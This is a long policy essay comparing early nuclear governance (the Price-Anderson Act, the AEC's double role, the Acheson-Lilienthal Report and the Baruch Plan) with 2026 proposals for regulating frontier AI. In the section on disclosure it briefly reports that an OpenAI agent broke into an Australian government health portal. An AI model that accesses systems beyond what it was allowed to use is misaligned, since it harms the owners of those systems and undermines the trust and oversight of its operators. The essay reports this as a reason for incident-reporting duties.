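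Few companies wanted to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. Even after pooling their resources, private insurers could offer only $60 million of cover per reactor. In March 1957 the AEC published a Brookhaven National Laboratory study of a worst-case accident at a large reactor near a city. It estimated that such an accident was extremely unlikely but could cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage.

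Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of September 1957. Companies had to buy the private insurance available, and the government promised up to $500 million more. The act capped total compensation at $560 million, or 8 percent of the worst-case property damage. Companies paid $30 a year per megawatt of a reactor's heat output for the government's coverage, regardless of how well the reactor was designed.

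Congress meant the scheme to last ten years but has renewed it ever since. In 1966 it required companies to waive most of their legal defences after a serious accident, so that victims would not have to prove negligence. In 1975 it began to replace the government's share with a levy on all reactor owners, payable after an accident. The cap is now about $16 billion, and no American accident has led to claims near that amount. Insurers paid about $71 million over the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The scheme has therefore compensated people for a moderate accident, but it has never been used for the kind Congress had in mind.

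### The AEC as promoter and regulator

After 1954 the AEC made weapons, encouraged private nuclear power and regulated its safety. Governments gave the IAEA a similar double role in 1957. The US arrangement had a practical justification, because almost everyone who understood reactors worked for the AEC or its contractors. Samuel Walker and Thomas Wellock, historians at the agency that later took over regulation, argue in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (2010) that the AEC's jobs were incompatible, and that the priority it gave to weapons and promotion gradually weakened public trust in the AEC on safety.

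A dispute over a reactor near Detroit shows how this happened. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build the Fermi plant, an experimental breeder reactor, which makes more fissile material than it uses. The AEC's own committee of safety experts reported that nobody yet had enough information to be sure the reactor would be safe at that site. The AEC issued the construction permit two months later and tried to keep the report private. Furious members of the Joint Committee used the Price-Anderson Act to make the experts' reports public and require hearings on licences. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but nobody was hurt.

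Something similar happened with the emergency systems meant to flood an overheating reactor with water. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, the water did not reach the mock core in the way engineers had expected. The AEC adopted interim rules and kept licensing reactors. At hearings that began in 1972, specialists from its own laboratories described doubts that the agency had played down.

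In 1974, Congress split the AEC. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing, and another agency took over weapons and research. But after the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC.

In both cases the agency overrode or muffled its own experts, which is good evidence that the double role distorted its decisions. There is only weak evidence that the double role physically harmed people living near commercial reactors. It mostly damaged the AEC's credibility, which the agency could not easily recover when it later told people that reactors were safe.

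### American choices on AI in 2026

Congress passed the 1946 Act within a year of Hiroshima but has passed no comparable law on frontier AI. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three serious proposals under consideration as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

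The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of these bills. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first version as H.R. 9925 in July, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was among the co-sponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the new text. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a discussion draft.

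The companies circulated or signed two other documents. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. On 29 September executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House, which President Trump also signed. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), a critical account, reports that the commitment encourages companies to adopt internal controls and hire an outside auditor. The auditor would report to an independent committee, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta explained that this committee was each company's own board.

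| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who would test models | How the government could stop one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Not law; no formal Republican sponsor | Independent verifiers | By blocking a dangerous model, though without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Announced 3 December | Independent verifiers | By refusing approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies | By blocking release of an unacceptably dangerous model |
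| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October; under revision | Evaluators who need no licence | By showing a court that catastrophe is imminent |
| White House commitment | Signed 29 September; voluntary | Auditors hired by the companies | No power to do so |

The details of Anthropic's draft come from The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The current Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

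These proposals are closer to the 1954 Act, under which private companies owned the reactors and the government supervised them, than to the 1946 Act, which made the government the owner of fissile material. None of them would give the government ownership of frontier models. In 1946 Congress could claim ownership cheaply because the government had already paid for nearly everything. To do the same with AI, it would have to take over some of the most valuable companies in the world.

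The main difference in licensing is who bears the burden of proof. A utility had to satisfy the AEC before it could run a reactor. The MONITOR Act would put AI developers in the same position, while the July version of the FRONTIER Act put the burden on the government. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the commerce secretary could suspend a model only after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe, defined as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, whereas "adequate protection" in nuclear law is a minimum a reactor must meet however useful its electricity is.

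Anthropic's draft would require even more of the government. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. The argument has some merit, because the administration already has informal influence over releases. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 ruled out mandatory licensing before deployment, yet Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The White House has also given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, so the September commitment may be becoming less voluntary.

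In 1946 the government held the nuclear secrets and Congress worried about leaks, whereas in 2026 companies hold the secrets about AI and most of the bills are meant to make them disclose information. The July FRONTIER Act would have made large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, including those arising from internal use. OpenAI's conduct suggests why a legal duty to report might matter. By Görgen's account, OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government health portal, but it did not tell the government until 10 September, when it used a public mailbox.

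The closest thing in AI to restricted data is an export control. Mills reports that in June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, the first time it had applied such controls directly to model weights. These controls cover particular files, whereas restricted data covers ideas, including those a person works out independently.

All three bills would place the new regulator inside the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business. This is the same kind of conflict of interest the AEC had, though milder because the department does not build models. The conflict is sharper in the White House commitment, under which a product's safety audit would go to a board that wants the product released.

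### Adapting nuclear liability to AI

The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a separate House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The FRONTIER Act of July relied on fines, which punish a company without compensating its victims. The fines were up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order.

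Cristian Trout, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposes a scheme modelled on nuclear law. After an event that caused or could easily have caused a catastrophe, the model's developer alone would be liable, up to a cap, even if it had been careful, and it would have to carry insurance. Trout wants the insurance mainly because a company has little financial reason to worry about damage beyond what it could pay before going bankrupt. An insurer that might have to pay has reason to study the risk, monitor the company and charge more for dangerous practices. Making one party responsible also spares insurers from covering the same accident under several policies.

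The nuclear precedent supports this less firmly than Trout suggests. Insurers inspected plants, but the same law capped what they and the owners could lose, and critics have long called that cap a subsidy. Reactors also fail one at a time, and a claimant can usually tell which one failed. Copies of a single AI model run in thousands of places and could fail together. A court might also struggle to decide who was responsible: the developer, the user or someone who had modified the model.

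Some losses would also be too large for any insurer to cover. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes that the government cover these losses and charge developers a fee based on risk, which it would estimate by surveying experts, including the developers' own. This improves on the flat charge of 1957, which gave nobody a reason to build a safer reactor. But it depends on experts being able to estimate the chance of events that have never happened, and compensation doesn't help if nobody survives to claim it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of another policy blueprint, makes the more immediate criticism that the blueprint stated liability as a single principle and left others to turn it into a usable standard.

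### The case against nuclear-style licensing

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful models, before the federal government turned against regulation. Opponents of licensing make several arguments, some stronger than others.

One objection to licences is that they protect large companies from smaller competitors. Whether they do depends on the threshold. The July text of the FRONTIER Act required continuous outside verification only for developers that had revenues above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A licence limited to such companies would burden the leaders but not newcomers. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected to an earlier draft because audits and data-sharing could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan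 AI regulation bill*. The July text let companies redact trade secrets from their public reports while verifiers saw everything. This seems to answer his objection adequately if the verifiers are secure.

Critics also point out that the NRC authorised no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. Regulation added cost and delay, but utilities cancelled many plants because electricity demand slowed in the 1970s and interest rates rose. Under the AEC, licensing had coincided with a boom in orders. The record shows that a licensing system can be too quick as well as become very slow.

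A harder problem is that anyone can copy a model, whereas a reactor stays where it is built. The RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) concludes that nuclear-style governance might suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and relies on physical assets that governments can monitor. Frontier training fits this description fairly well because it needs huge numbers of chips, but a downloaded model doesn't fit it. An American licence also would not bind Chinese developers. Licensing could still delay the most dangerous capabilities at the companies that reach them first. It would have to cover use inside the company too, as the SAFE AI Act would, because a developer can do a great deal with a model before releasing it.

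The best objection is that there is no agreed test for whether a frontier model is safe. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than the law, so Congress should license competing verifiers and avoid rules that are hard to change. *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes him in support of the July bill. But verifiers and licences are compatible, and the MONITOR Act would use both. The AEC also licensed reactors before engineers had settled how their emergency cooling would behave. Its mistake was to treat that question as settled, and a verifier competing for a developer's business could easily do the same.

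Supporters of binding rules reply that the alternative is to trust the companies. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, cites Congress's failure to regulate social media. In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and other organisations ask for mandatory government standards, because companies decide how much to disclose when openness is voluntary. This is a persuasive argument for legal duties, but it does not supply the missing test. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that a requirement to evaluate models before release is only as strong as the agency behind it. It suggests that, with roughly five frontier developers, government evaluators could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. The SAFE AI Act takes that approach, but most of its measures would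 start 18 months after it became law, when developers would probably be several generations past the models that prompted it.

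## The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

An American law settling who owned the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford could not stop other countries from building their own. To prevent that, the United States needed a proposal for the UNAEC, and at the start of 1946 it had none. On 7 January Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, to study controls. Its other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former assistant secretary of war. The committee decided it first needed a study of the facts, and on 23 January it gave the job to five consultants.

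*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), finished on 16 March, soon became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Its main proposal was an Atomic Development Authority (ADA), an international body that would own the world's uranium and do all the dangerous atomic work itself. Nations could do the rest under licence.

### Seven weeks of work

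David Lilienthal, who chaired the board of consultants, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company. Chester Barnard was president of a telephone company, Harry Winne was in charge of engineering policy at General Electric, and Charles Thomas was a chemist and vice president of Monsanto. Oppenheimer was the only physicist and supplied many of the plan's main ideas.

The board worked on almost nothing else for just over seven weeks. Its members toured Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, questioned scientists, engineers and geologists, and met almost continuously from 25 February. Their views differed widely at first, and they expected only to list options with their strengths and weaknesses. Within about a month they agreed on the essentials of a single plan. They attributed their agreement to the facts, and thought that anyone who studied the facts as closely would have a similar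 experience.

That was probably too hopeful. The board's five members were all Americans who spent weeks together, with one of them explaining the physics to the others, so they may have agreed for reasons other than the evidence. They also had unlimited access to secret information, which Soviet diplomats would not get. Acheson's committee argued over two drafts with the board and then recommended the report as "a place to begin" rather than as a final plan.

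### Why inspection alone would fail

In 1945 most people who thought about controlling atomic energy wanted to ban the bomb, let each country develop atomic power, and send inspectors to check compliance. The Board of Consultants started with the same plan but unanimously abandoned it.

Because a national reactor or enrichment plant would be legal, inspectors would have to work out what its owners meant to do with the product. They would need to follow the material through every stage from the mine onwards, because no single check was reliable enough. The board cited an estimate that one gaseous diffusion plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. Inspectors would also have to keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The board thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else.

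The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also doubted that good engineers would become inspectors, since the work was mostly auditing and looking for bad faith. Weaker inspectors would soon fall behind the people they were watching, and nobody can search effectively for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. Meanwhile, countries would still compete for uranium and build plants that they could convert to make weapons, so they would remain suspicious of one another.

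This verdict was too sweeping, since the IAEA has inspected nationally owned plants for decades. But the board was designing a system for great powers. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) point out in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that the IAEA's model applies largely to regional powers, and that great powers have not submitted to similarly invasive monitoring.

### Uranium as a boundary

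The board became more hopeful when it looked at the raw materials. Uranium is the only material found in nature in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium cannot do so by itself, but a reactor with enough uranium can turn it into another bomb material. The board therefore wanted the ADA to control thorium too, in case some uranium escaped its control. Neither metal had much commercial use in 1946, and geologists believed rich deposits formed only under very special conditions, so the ADA could concentrate on a limited number of places.

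The consultants did not say this would always be true. They wanted a system that would work for "the next decade or two" and could cover new materials if necessary.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report's assumption that atomic weapons would require uranium held up better than its assumptions about where uranium could be found. The board doubted that anyone would soon reproduce fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the sun, but the United States did it in a bomb less than seven years later. Uranium remained indispensable, however, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off. Prospectors later found uranium in places where nobody had expected it, so the ADA would have had to watch far more ground than the board assumed.

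### Dangerous and safe activities

The board divided the field of atomic energy in two rather than give all of it to the ADA. Giving the ADA everything would have been the simplest plan, but the board thought it would disrupt so much of industry that governments might never agree to it, as the chapter reproduced by Atomic Archive explains.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report classed an activity as dangerous if it solved, or could solve after small changes, any one of three problems in making a bomb: getting the ore, producing enough fissile material, and turning that material into a weapon. A uranium mine was therefore dangerous, even though its owner would still need several other plants to make a bomb.

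| Activity | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | Supplies the raw material |
| Enriching uranium | Dangerous | Produces uranium-235 |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | Dangerous | Produces plutonium |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | Leads directly to weapons |
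| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Safe | Cannot contribute to a weapon |
| Running small research reactors on denatured fuel | Safe | Too little material, and too little power to make more |
| Running power reactors on denatured fuel | Safe with some supervision | The fuel is hard to convert for a bomb |

Denatured fuel is fissile material mixed with another isotope of the same element to make it harder to use in a bomb. The board admitted that large power reactors were a marginal case. The ADA would have to check that their design left no room to insert uranium or thorium to make new fissile material. The board estimated that a country diverting the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs.

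The safe reactors also depended on the dangerous ones for their fuel. The ADA would generate about one kilowatt in its own plants for every kilowatt from a safe reactor, so an international monopoly would own roughly half of the world's atomic power. The board expected the line between dangerous and safe to move as the technology changed, and assigned the ADA to review it.

### How the ADA would catch cheating

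Under the Atomic Development Authority (ADA), any uranium mine that the ADA did not run would be illegal, whatever its owners said it was for. The board called this a "red light". Under an inspection system, by contrast, a national mine is legal until somebody proves that its ore is going to a bomb. The red light is the best idea in the report because inspectors would only have to establish whether a mine or plant exists, rather than what a government intends to do with it.

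The ADA would survey the world for uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and own or lease the deposits. It would build and operate the enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and sell the by-product power. It would own all fissile material and lease denatured fuel to nations, which would need its approval for their reactor designs. It would also research atomic explosives, because the board thought it could not recognise the start of a secret programme without understanding new weapons.

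Doing this work would also make the ADA better at inspection. Its engineers would visit national reactors to give technical advice and notice more than an auditor could. It could choose plant designs that made theft easy to detect and refuse to mine deposits that were hard to audit. Scientists would be more willing to join an organisation that was developing a new source of energy than one that only policed other people.

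Ownership would not reveal a hidden mine. The board argued that a secret programme large enough to matter would involve so many difficult steps that it "should be impossible to hide", but elsewhere it conceded that a country might conceal even a vast effort. The ADA's geologists would need the right to enter any region. For other suspicious sites, the board suggested that the ADA present its evidence to an international court, which could then ask the country's government to let inspectors in.

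This was a lot to ask of the Soviet Union, where foreigners could hardly travel. Conant and Groves told the board that it had played down inspection too much, and Conant considered free access vital. McCloy wondered whether the plan might open up Soviet society. Acheson replied that negotiations about atomic energy could not settle the basic quarrels between the United States and the Soviet Union.

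The board left most questions about running the ADA to later negotiators. It suggested that the Security Council might oversee it, much as committees of Congress oversee American agencies. The board did not say how much to pay owners for their uranium, which mines should operate when there was too much ore, or who should get the cheap power.

### Spreading the plants among nations

The board recognised that, as long as the United States had all the large plants, other countries could protect themselves only by trusting American intentions or starting secret programmes. It therefore wanted the ADA's charter to spread plants and stockpiles around the world so that no country had a clear advantage.

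The ADA could not have defended these plants against their host countries, and the board thought a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. The plan relied instead on other countries having plants too. If one government seized the plants on its territory, everyone would know what it intended, and the others could take over their own and start making bombs at about the same time. The ADA would also keep its stocks of bomb material small and denature them where it could.

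This is deterrence, with factories in place of finished weapons. It would have given the Soviet Union a reason to accept the plan. But if the system collapsed, several countries would be close to building a bomb, and countries without plants would have to rely on those that had them. The board could reply that the American monopoly would end anyway. It noted that most people expected the position to change profoundly within five to twenty years.

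### What the United States would disclose, and when

The plan required the United States to share its secrets, but not all at once. In the letter that accompanied the report, Acheson's committee described four points at which it might do so:

1. During the United Nations talks, it would give delegates enough theory to judge whether the plan could work.
2. Once governments had created the ADA, it would hand over most of the remaining science.
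3. By the time the ADA was ready to run plants, it would supply the industrial know-how.
4. At the last stage, when the ADA took up research on explosives, it would explain how to build a bomb.

The committee estimated how much time the first disclosure might save another country in building a bomb. A country with the industry, scientists and uranium to build one within five years might save as much as a year. The committee seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could move that fast, and thought that a slower programme would gain little. Barnard and colleagues were less willing to give a figure, because nobody knew what a rival had already worked out. But they found that everything in the first disclosure was either already public or on a list of secrets that senior Manhattan Project scientists thought the United States should release for its own good, even without international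 control.

The Soviet Union tested a bomb less than three and a half years later, so the committee was wrong to doubt that anyone could do so within five years. But if anything, it overestimated what the United States would lose by giving a briefing on general theory, because Soviet spies had already supplied far more than such a briefing would contain.

Physical control would also move in steps, from raw materials to production plants and then to explosives. The United States would have to stop making bombs at some point, but not when it proposed the plan or when the ADA opened. The board left the timetable to the negotiators, reasoning that the timetable affected whether countries would accept the plan but not whether the finished system would work. The board was right about the engineering, but the timetable was a large part of what the Soviet government was being asked to accept, since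 it might have to admit foreign geologists while the United States still had its bombs. Baruch kept the idea of stages when he presented the American plan in June, and added punishments that no country could veto.

### Denaturing and the statement of 9 April

The State Department published the report on 28 March, and readers soon focused on denaturing. The board wrote that both uranium-235 and plutonium could be denatured by adding an isotope, and would still work as reactor fuel. No known method could make an effective bomb from the denatured material unless a country first separated out the added isotope, which takes a complicated plant.

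The board did not name the isotopes or explain why they worked, because that information was secret. Time magazine called denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report and said that only a few insiders knew how to do it.

The claim about denaturing mattered because the plan relied on it to let nations have their own power reactors. If denaturing did not work, the Atomic Development Authority would have to run every large reactor itself, and the plan would come close to the total monopoly that the board thought governments would reject.

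Groves called together twelve scientists who had worked on the bomb, including Oppenheimer and Thomas, and the State Department (1946) released their statement on 9 April. They wrote that a country would probably need one to three years to build plants to re-separate denatured material and process enough for a significant number of bombs. A country that already had the plants would need only some months. Unless there was good reason to think that no such plants existed, it would be unwise to count on even one year. They added that denaturing could not provide adequate safety by itself, and that this had never been claimed in the report.

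The scientists presented all this as a clarification, but they weakened one of the report's claims. The report had said that known methods could not make effective bombs from denatured material. The scientists wrote that in some cases denaturing would not entirely prevent a weapon, only make it much less powerful.

Their statement also showed that the plan's reasoning was circular. The board wanted denaturing to reduce the need for inspection, but denaturing gave a long warning only if inspectors could be sure that nobody had a hidden re-separation plant. Controlling uranium ore would not help to find one, because the plant would run on fuel that the ADA had supplied. A government that seized one of the ADA's enrichment plants would not need a hidden plant, since it would already have the right type of equipment.

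Later experience supported the claim for uranium much better than for plutonium. Diluting uranium-235 with enough uranium-238 does make a bomb impractical, and most nuclear power stations today run on fuel of that kind. The natural way to denature plutonium is to leave in more plutonium-240, which tends to set off the chain reaction too early. But in 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made with what it called reactor-grade plutonium, which has more plutonium-240 than weapon designers prefer. The government revealed the test in 1977 and has released few details beyond a yield of less than 20 kilotons (Jones 2013, *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium …*). The test shows that nobody should have relied on denaturing plutonium, but not exactly how far denaturing fails, because people still argue about how much plutonium-240 the bomb contained.

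In March 1946, a central part of American policy rested on a technical claim that the public, most of Congress and every foreign government had no way to check. The April statement was a reasonable attempt to address this by giving a range of times, stating the condition they depended on, and naming the twelve scientists responsible. An attentive reader could see that the plan still needed a way to find hidden plants. But Groves had chosen all twelve scientists, all of them still worked for the Manhattan Project or advised it, and two had written the original report, so outsiders had to take the figure of one to three years on trust.

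A similar problem could arise with AI if a company announced that it had removed dangerous abilities from a model, but kept its tests secret because they would help attackers. The statement of April 1946 suggests asking the company how long a capable group would need to restore those abilities, and what that estimate assumes. It would also matter whether a decision to treat the model as safe could be reversed. The board asked how the ADA could take back an activity that it had wrongly classed as safe, but never really answered the question. Doing so would be hard with a reactor and impossible with a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

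### Proposals for an AI monopoly or joint project

Emery-Xu and colleagues think governments should reconsider the 1946 design as a way to govern AI powerful enough to transform parts of the economy or society quickly and irreversibly. Under this option, which they call an International Monopoly, a single international body would control the resources needed to build such systems. They reach it much as the board did, by first doubting that inspection would work. They reviewed arms control treaties since 1868 and found no clear case of major powers accepting verified limits on developing a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. The major powers renounced biological weapons, but they had nuclear weapons as a substitute, and the treaty had no provisions for verification.

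If an AI monopoly controlled the supply of advanced chips, as the ADA would have controlled uranium, it would need less intrusive monitoring than a system of limits on national programmes. As with the board's "red light", inspectors would not have to study a country's training runs to decide which were acceptable, because no country would be allowed to have the computing power for the largest ones. Companies and universities could still write code and analyse data, as long as nobody could build the most powerful systems without the monopoly.

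Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe a monopoly that might not need a ban. If the United States and the European Union pooled their resources, they might get so far ahead that nobody else would try to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not recommend a monopoly outright. They think it is too early to choose, and that a club modelled on the NPT, in which leading powers stop others from getting the technology, would be more feasible.

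A joint project is not necessarily a monopoly. Emery-Xu and colleagues list a "CERN for AI" as an example of the monopoly approach, but CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, does not stop anyone else from building an accelerator. A joint AI laboratory like CERN could share costs and knowledge, but unless governments also restricted its rivals, it might be just one more competitor. The same applies to the American-led partnership of allied governments and companies proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). It would be easier to set up than a global body because China would not have to agree, but for the same reason it would leave the main rivalry in place.

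Other writers would restrict development first and consider a joint project later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs, track chips and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines how such an agreement might end. One possibility it considers is a single global project that could balance development against safety research while restrictions on everyone else continued.

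The board would have had doubts about the first phase, because it argued that an agency that only prohibits things soon loses touch with the technology it is supposed to police. Scher and colleagues accept that new methods of developing AI could make their agreement less effective. A small joint research programme from the start might help, though it would also produce some of the knowledge the agreement was meant to hold back.

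### Objections and replies

An international monopoly would take a valuable technology away from national governments and, in the case of AI, from the companies that build most of it. In 1946 the board answered this objection by proposing to leave as much as possible in national hands. Emery-Xu and colleagues can give much the same answer, and add that a monopoly would interfere less with each country than constant inspection would. A monopoly would still require what *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* calls perhaps unprecedented coordination between states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that AI plans similar to the 1946 proposal face some of the obstacles that have long held back control of atomic energy. It sees better prospects for joint research on AI safety, beginning with Chinese experts joining existing international forums. This aim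 is much smaller, but it does not require anyone to give up a lead.

The monopoly might also become too powerful, or a few states might capture it and shut out the rest. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect poorer countries to be especially wary. One of their replies is that the monopoly might have no weapons to dominate anyone with, just as an international atomic laboratory would have had no means of delivering a bomb. This is less reassuring for AI, because a capable model can do damage through computer networks without missiles or aircraft.

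They also suggest technical protections. Each major power could hold a digital key, so that no large training run could start without the consent of all of them. If engineers can make this work, it would prevent secret training by the monopoly, but it would not control how people used a finished model, and countries without keys would gain nothing. They also suggest building the data centres where any major power could destroy them with conventional weapons and so shut the project down. The ADA's plants would instead have been spread out so that no country would gain by seizing them. Destroying a data centre might come too late, because someone could copy the model's weights first. A country that seized an atomic plant in 1946 would have needed months to make bombs with it, which would have given other countries time to respond.

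The most serious objection is that AI has no equivalent of uranium. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that atomic bombs are expensive and hard to hide, while "weaponized AI promises to be neither". This is truer of running a downloaded model than of training a frontier one, which still takes enormous numbers of chips. Zaidi and Dafoe add that governments could probably control the nuclear supply chain with less disruption to industry than the AI supply chain. Uranium had few other uses in 1946, whereas businesses everywhere depend on computer chips.

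Chips also differ from uranium in how much of them a project needs. Physics sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb, and better designs have reduced the amount needed only so far. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite evidence that in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, better methods have halved the computing needed to train a given model every six months. At that rate, it would fall to a sixteenth in two years. They reply that the most advanced models keep using more computing, so a monopoly could stay ahead. But they concede that if even modest AI could help someone make a biological weapon, staying ahead would not be enough, and the world would also need some form of global verification. To keep older capabilities out of reach, the monopoly would have to keep lowering its limit on computing power. Each reduction would bring more ordinary computers under its control,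 and eventually it would need the kind of inspection the board had designed the ADA to avoid.

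## The Baruch Plan, the Soviet reply and the vote of December 1946

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report was only advice to the secretary of state, so the United States still had to decide what to propose and who would propose it. On 18 March 1946, two days after the consultants finished, Truman named Bernard Baruch as American representative on the UNAEC. Baruch kept most of their design for an Atomic Development Authority (ADA), but he added punishments that no country could veto and left more of the mining in national and private hands. He presented the plan on 14 June. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed to ban the bomb first and discuss controls afterwards.

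### Why Truman and Byrnes chose Baruch

Baruch was a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents of both parties. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, Wu (1972) suggests that the administration hoped his reputation would give it more freedom in the negotiations. Congress was still arguing over the McMahon bill, and many members feared that diplomats would give away atomic secrets. Baruch promised the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in writing that he would disclose nothing until safeguards existed and make no agreement without Congress's approval. In return, the chairman agreed to skip Baruch's confirmation hearing.

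Baruch's reputation also made him hard to overrule. He resented the publication of the consultants' report because it might reduce him to a "messenger boy", and he was satisfied only after Truman and Byrnes assured him that his views would count. Truman and Baruch later disagreed about how much authority Baruch had. When a reporter asked on 20 June whether Baruch had been told to use the Acheson report, Truman answered only that Baruch had stated American policy "at the direction of the President" (Truman Library transcript, 1946).

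Baruch chose his deputies mainly from business, among them the banker John Hancock and the mining engineer Fred Searls. He asked Acheson's committee and the consultants to stay on as advisers, but they declined, partly because they wanted to remain free to criticise him. Hancock had not wanted the consultants anyway, because he thought scientists were "unbending" and carried that rigidity into politics.

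Oppenheimer went to Baruch's home on 5 April to explain the report. Hancock's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Oppenheimer called the proposed system "entirely incompatible" with the Soviet system as it stood, and thought the United States should make an honourable offer to find out whether the Soviets were willing to cooperate. Oppenheimer also expected Americans to act quickly if a country broke the rules. Hancock doubted this and considered the point the crux of the whole issue. He wrote that everyone had known Germany and Japan were rearming before the war, and nobody had stopped them.

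### How Baruch changed the plan

The consultants' plan would warn other countries if a government seized one of the ADA's plants, but it did not say how they should respond. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, says the consultants left this out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Wu instead reports that one consultant thought it presumptuous for technical advisers to recommend anything on such a political subject.

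Baruch thought a warning was not enough. He proposed sanctions, but Acheson's committee and the consultants all objected that these would not work under existing political conditions. Lilienthal conceded that the plan was only a warning device, but he and Acheson argued that absolute security was unattainable. Baruch kept pressing Byrnes, and Truman eventually approved both the sanctions and the removal of the veto over them.

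Baruch's speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, named five offences that the treaty should punish:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb illegally
- seizing a plant or other property that the ADA owned or licensed
- wilfully interfering with the ADA's work
- running a dangerous project without a licence from the ADA, or in breach of one.

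Baruch wanted punishment to be as immediate and certain as possible, but he left governments to decide what it should be. Any permanent member of the Security Council could have used its veto to escape punishment, so he proposed removing the veto only for atomic violations. He said there would be little time to act, because once the ADA had built plants around the world, a country that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

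Baruch's proposal to remove the veto over punishing violations reversed American policy. When governments negotiated the UN Charter in 1945, the United States had insisted on the veto, partly because the administration would not let other countries send American forces into action without its consent. Baruch had no obvious answer to the same worry in 1946. If the ultimate penalty was war, the Security Council would need troops, and his speech did not say whether a majority could commit American forces.

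Baruch also changed the consultants' plan for raw materials, under which the ADA would run the world's uranium mines. Searls told him this would be difficult, and mining executives lobbied against it. Hancock thought a country would refuse to hand over mines in which uranium was a by-product of something more valuable. The delegation preferred to license private mines, and Baruch suggested the word "dominion" for the ADA's power over ore. A later American memorandum explained that the ADA would own all uranium and thorium once produced, but could leave the mining to others under its control.

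Mine owners had good reason to prefer this, but it weakened the consultants' "red light", which made any mine outside the ADA illegal. If nations and companies could lawfully run mines, inspectors would have to check how much ore each mine produced and where it went.

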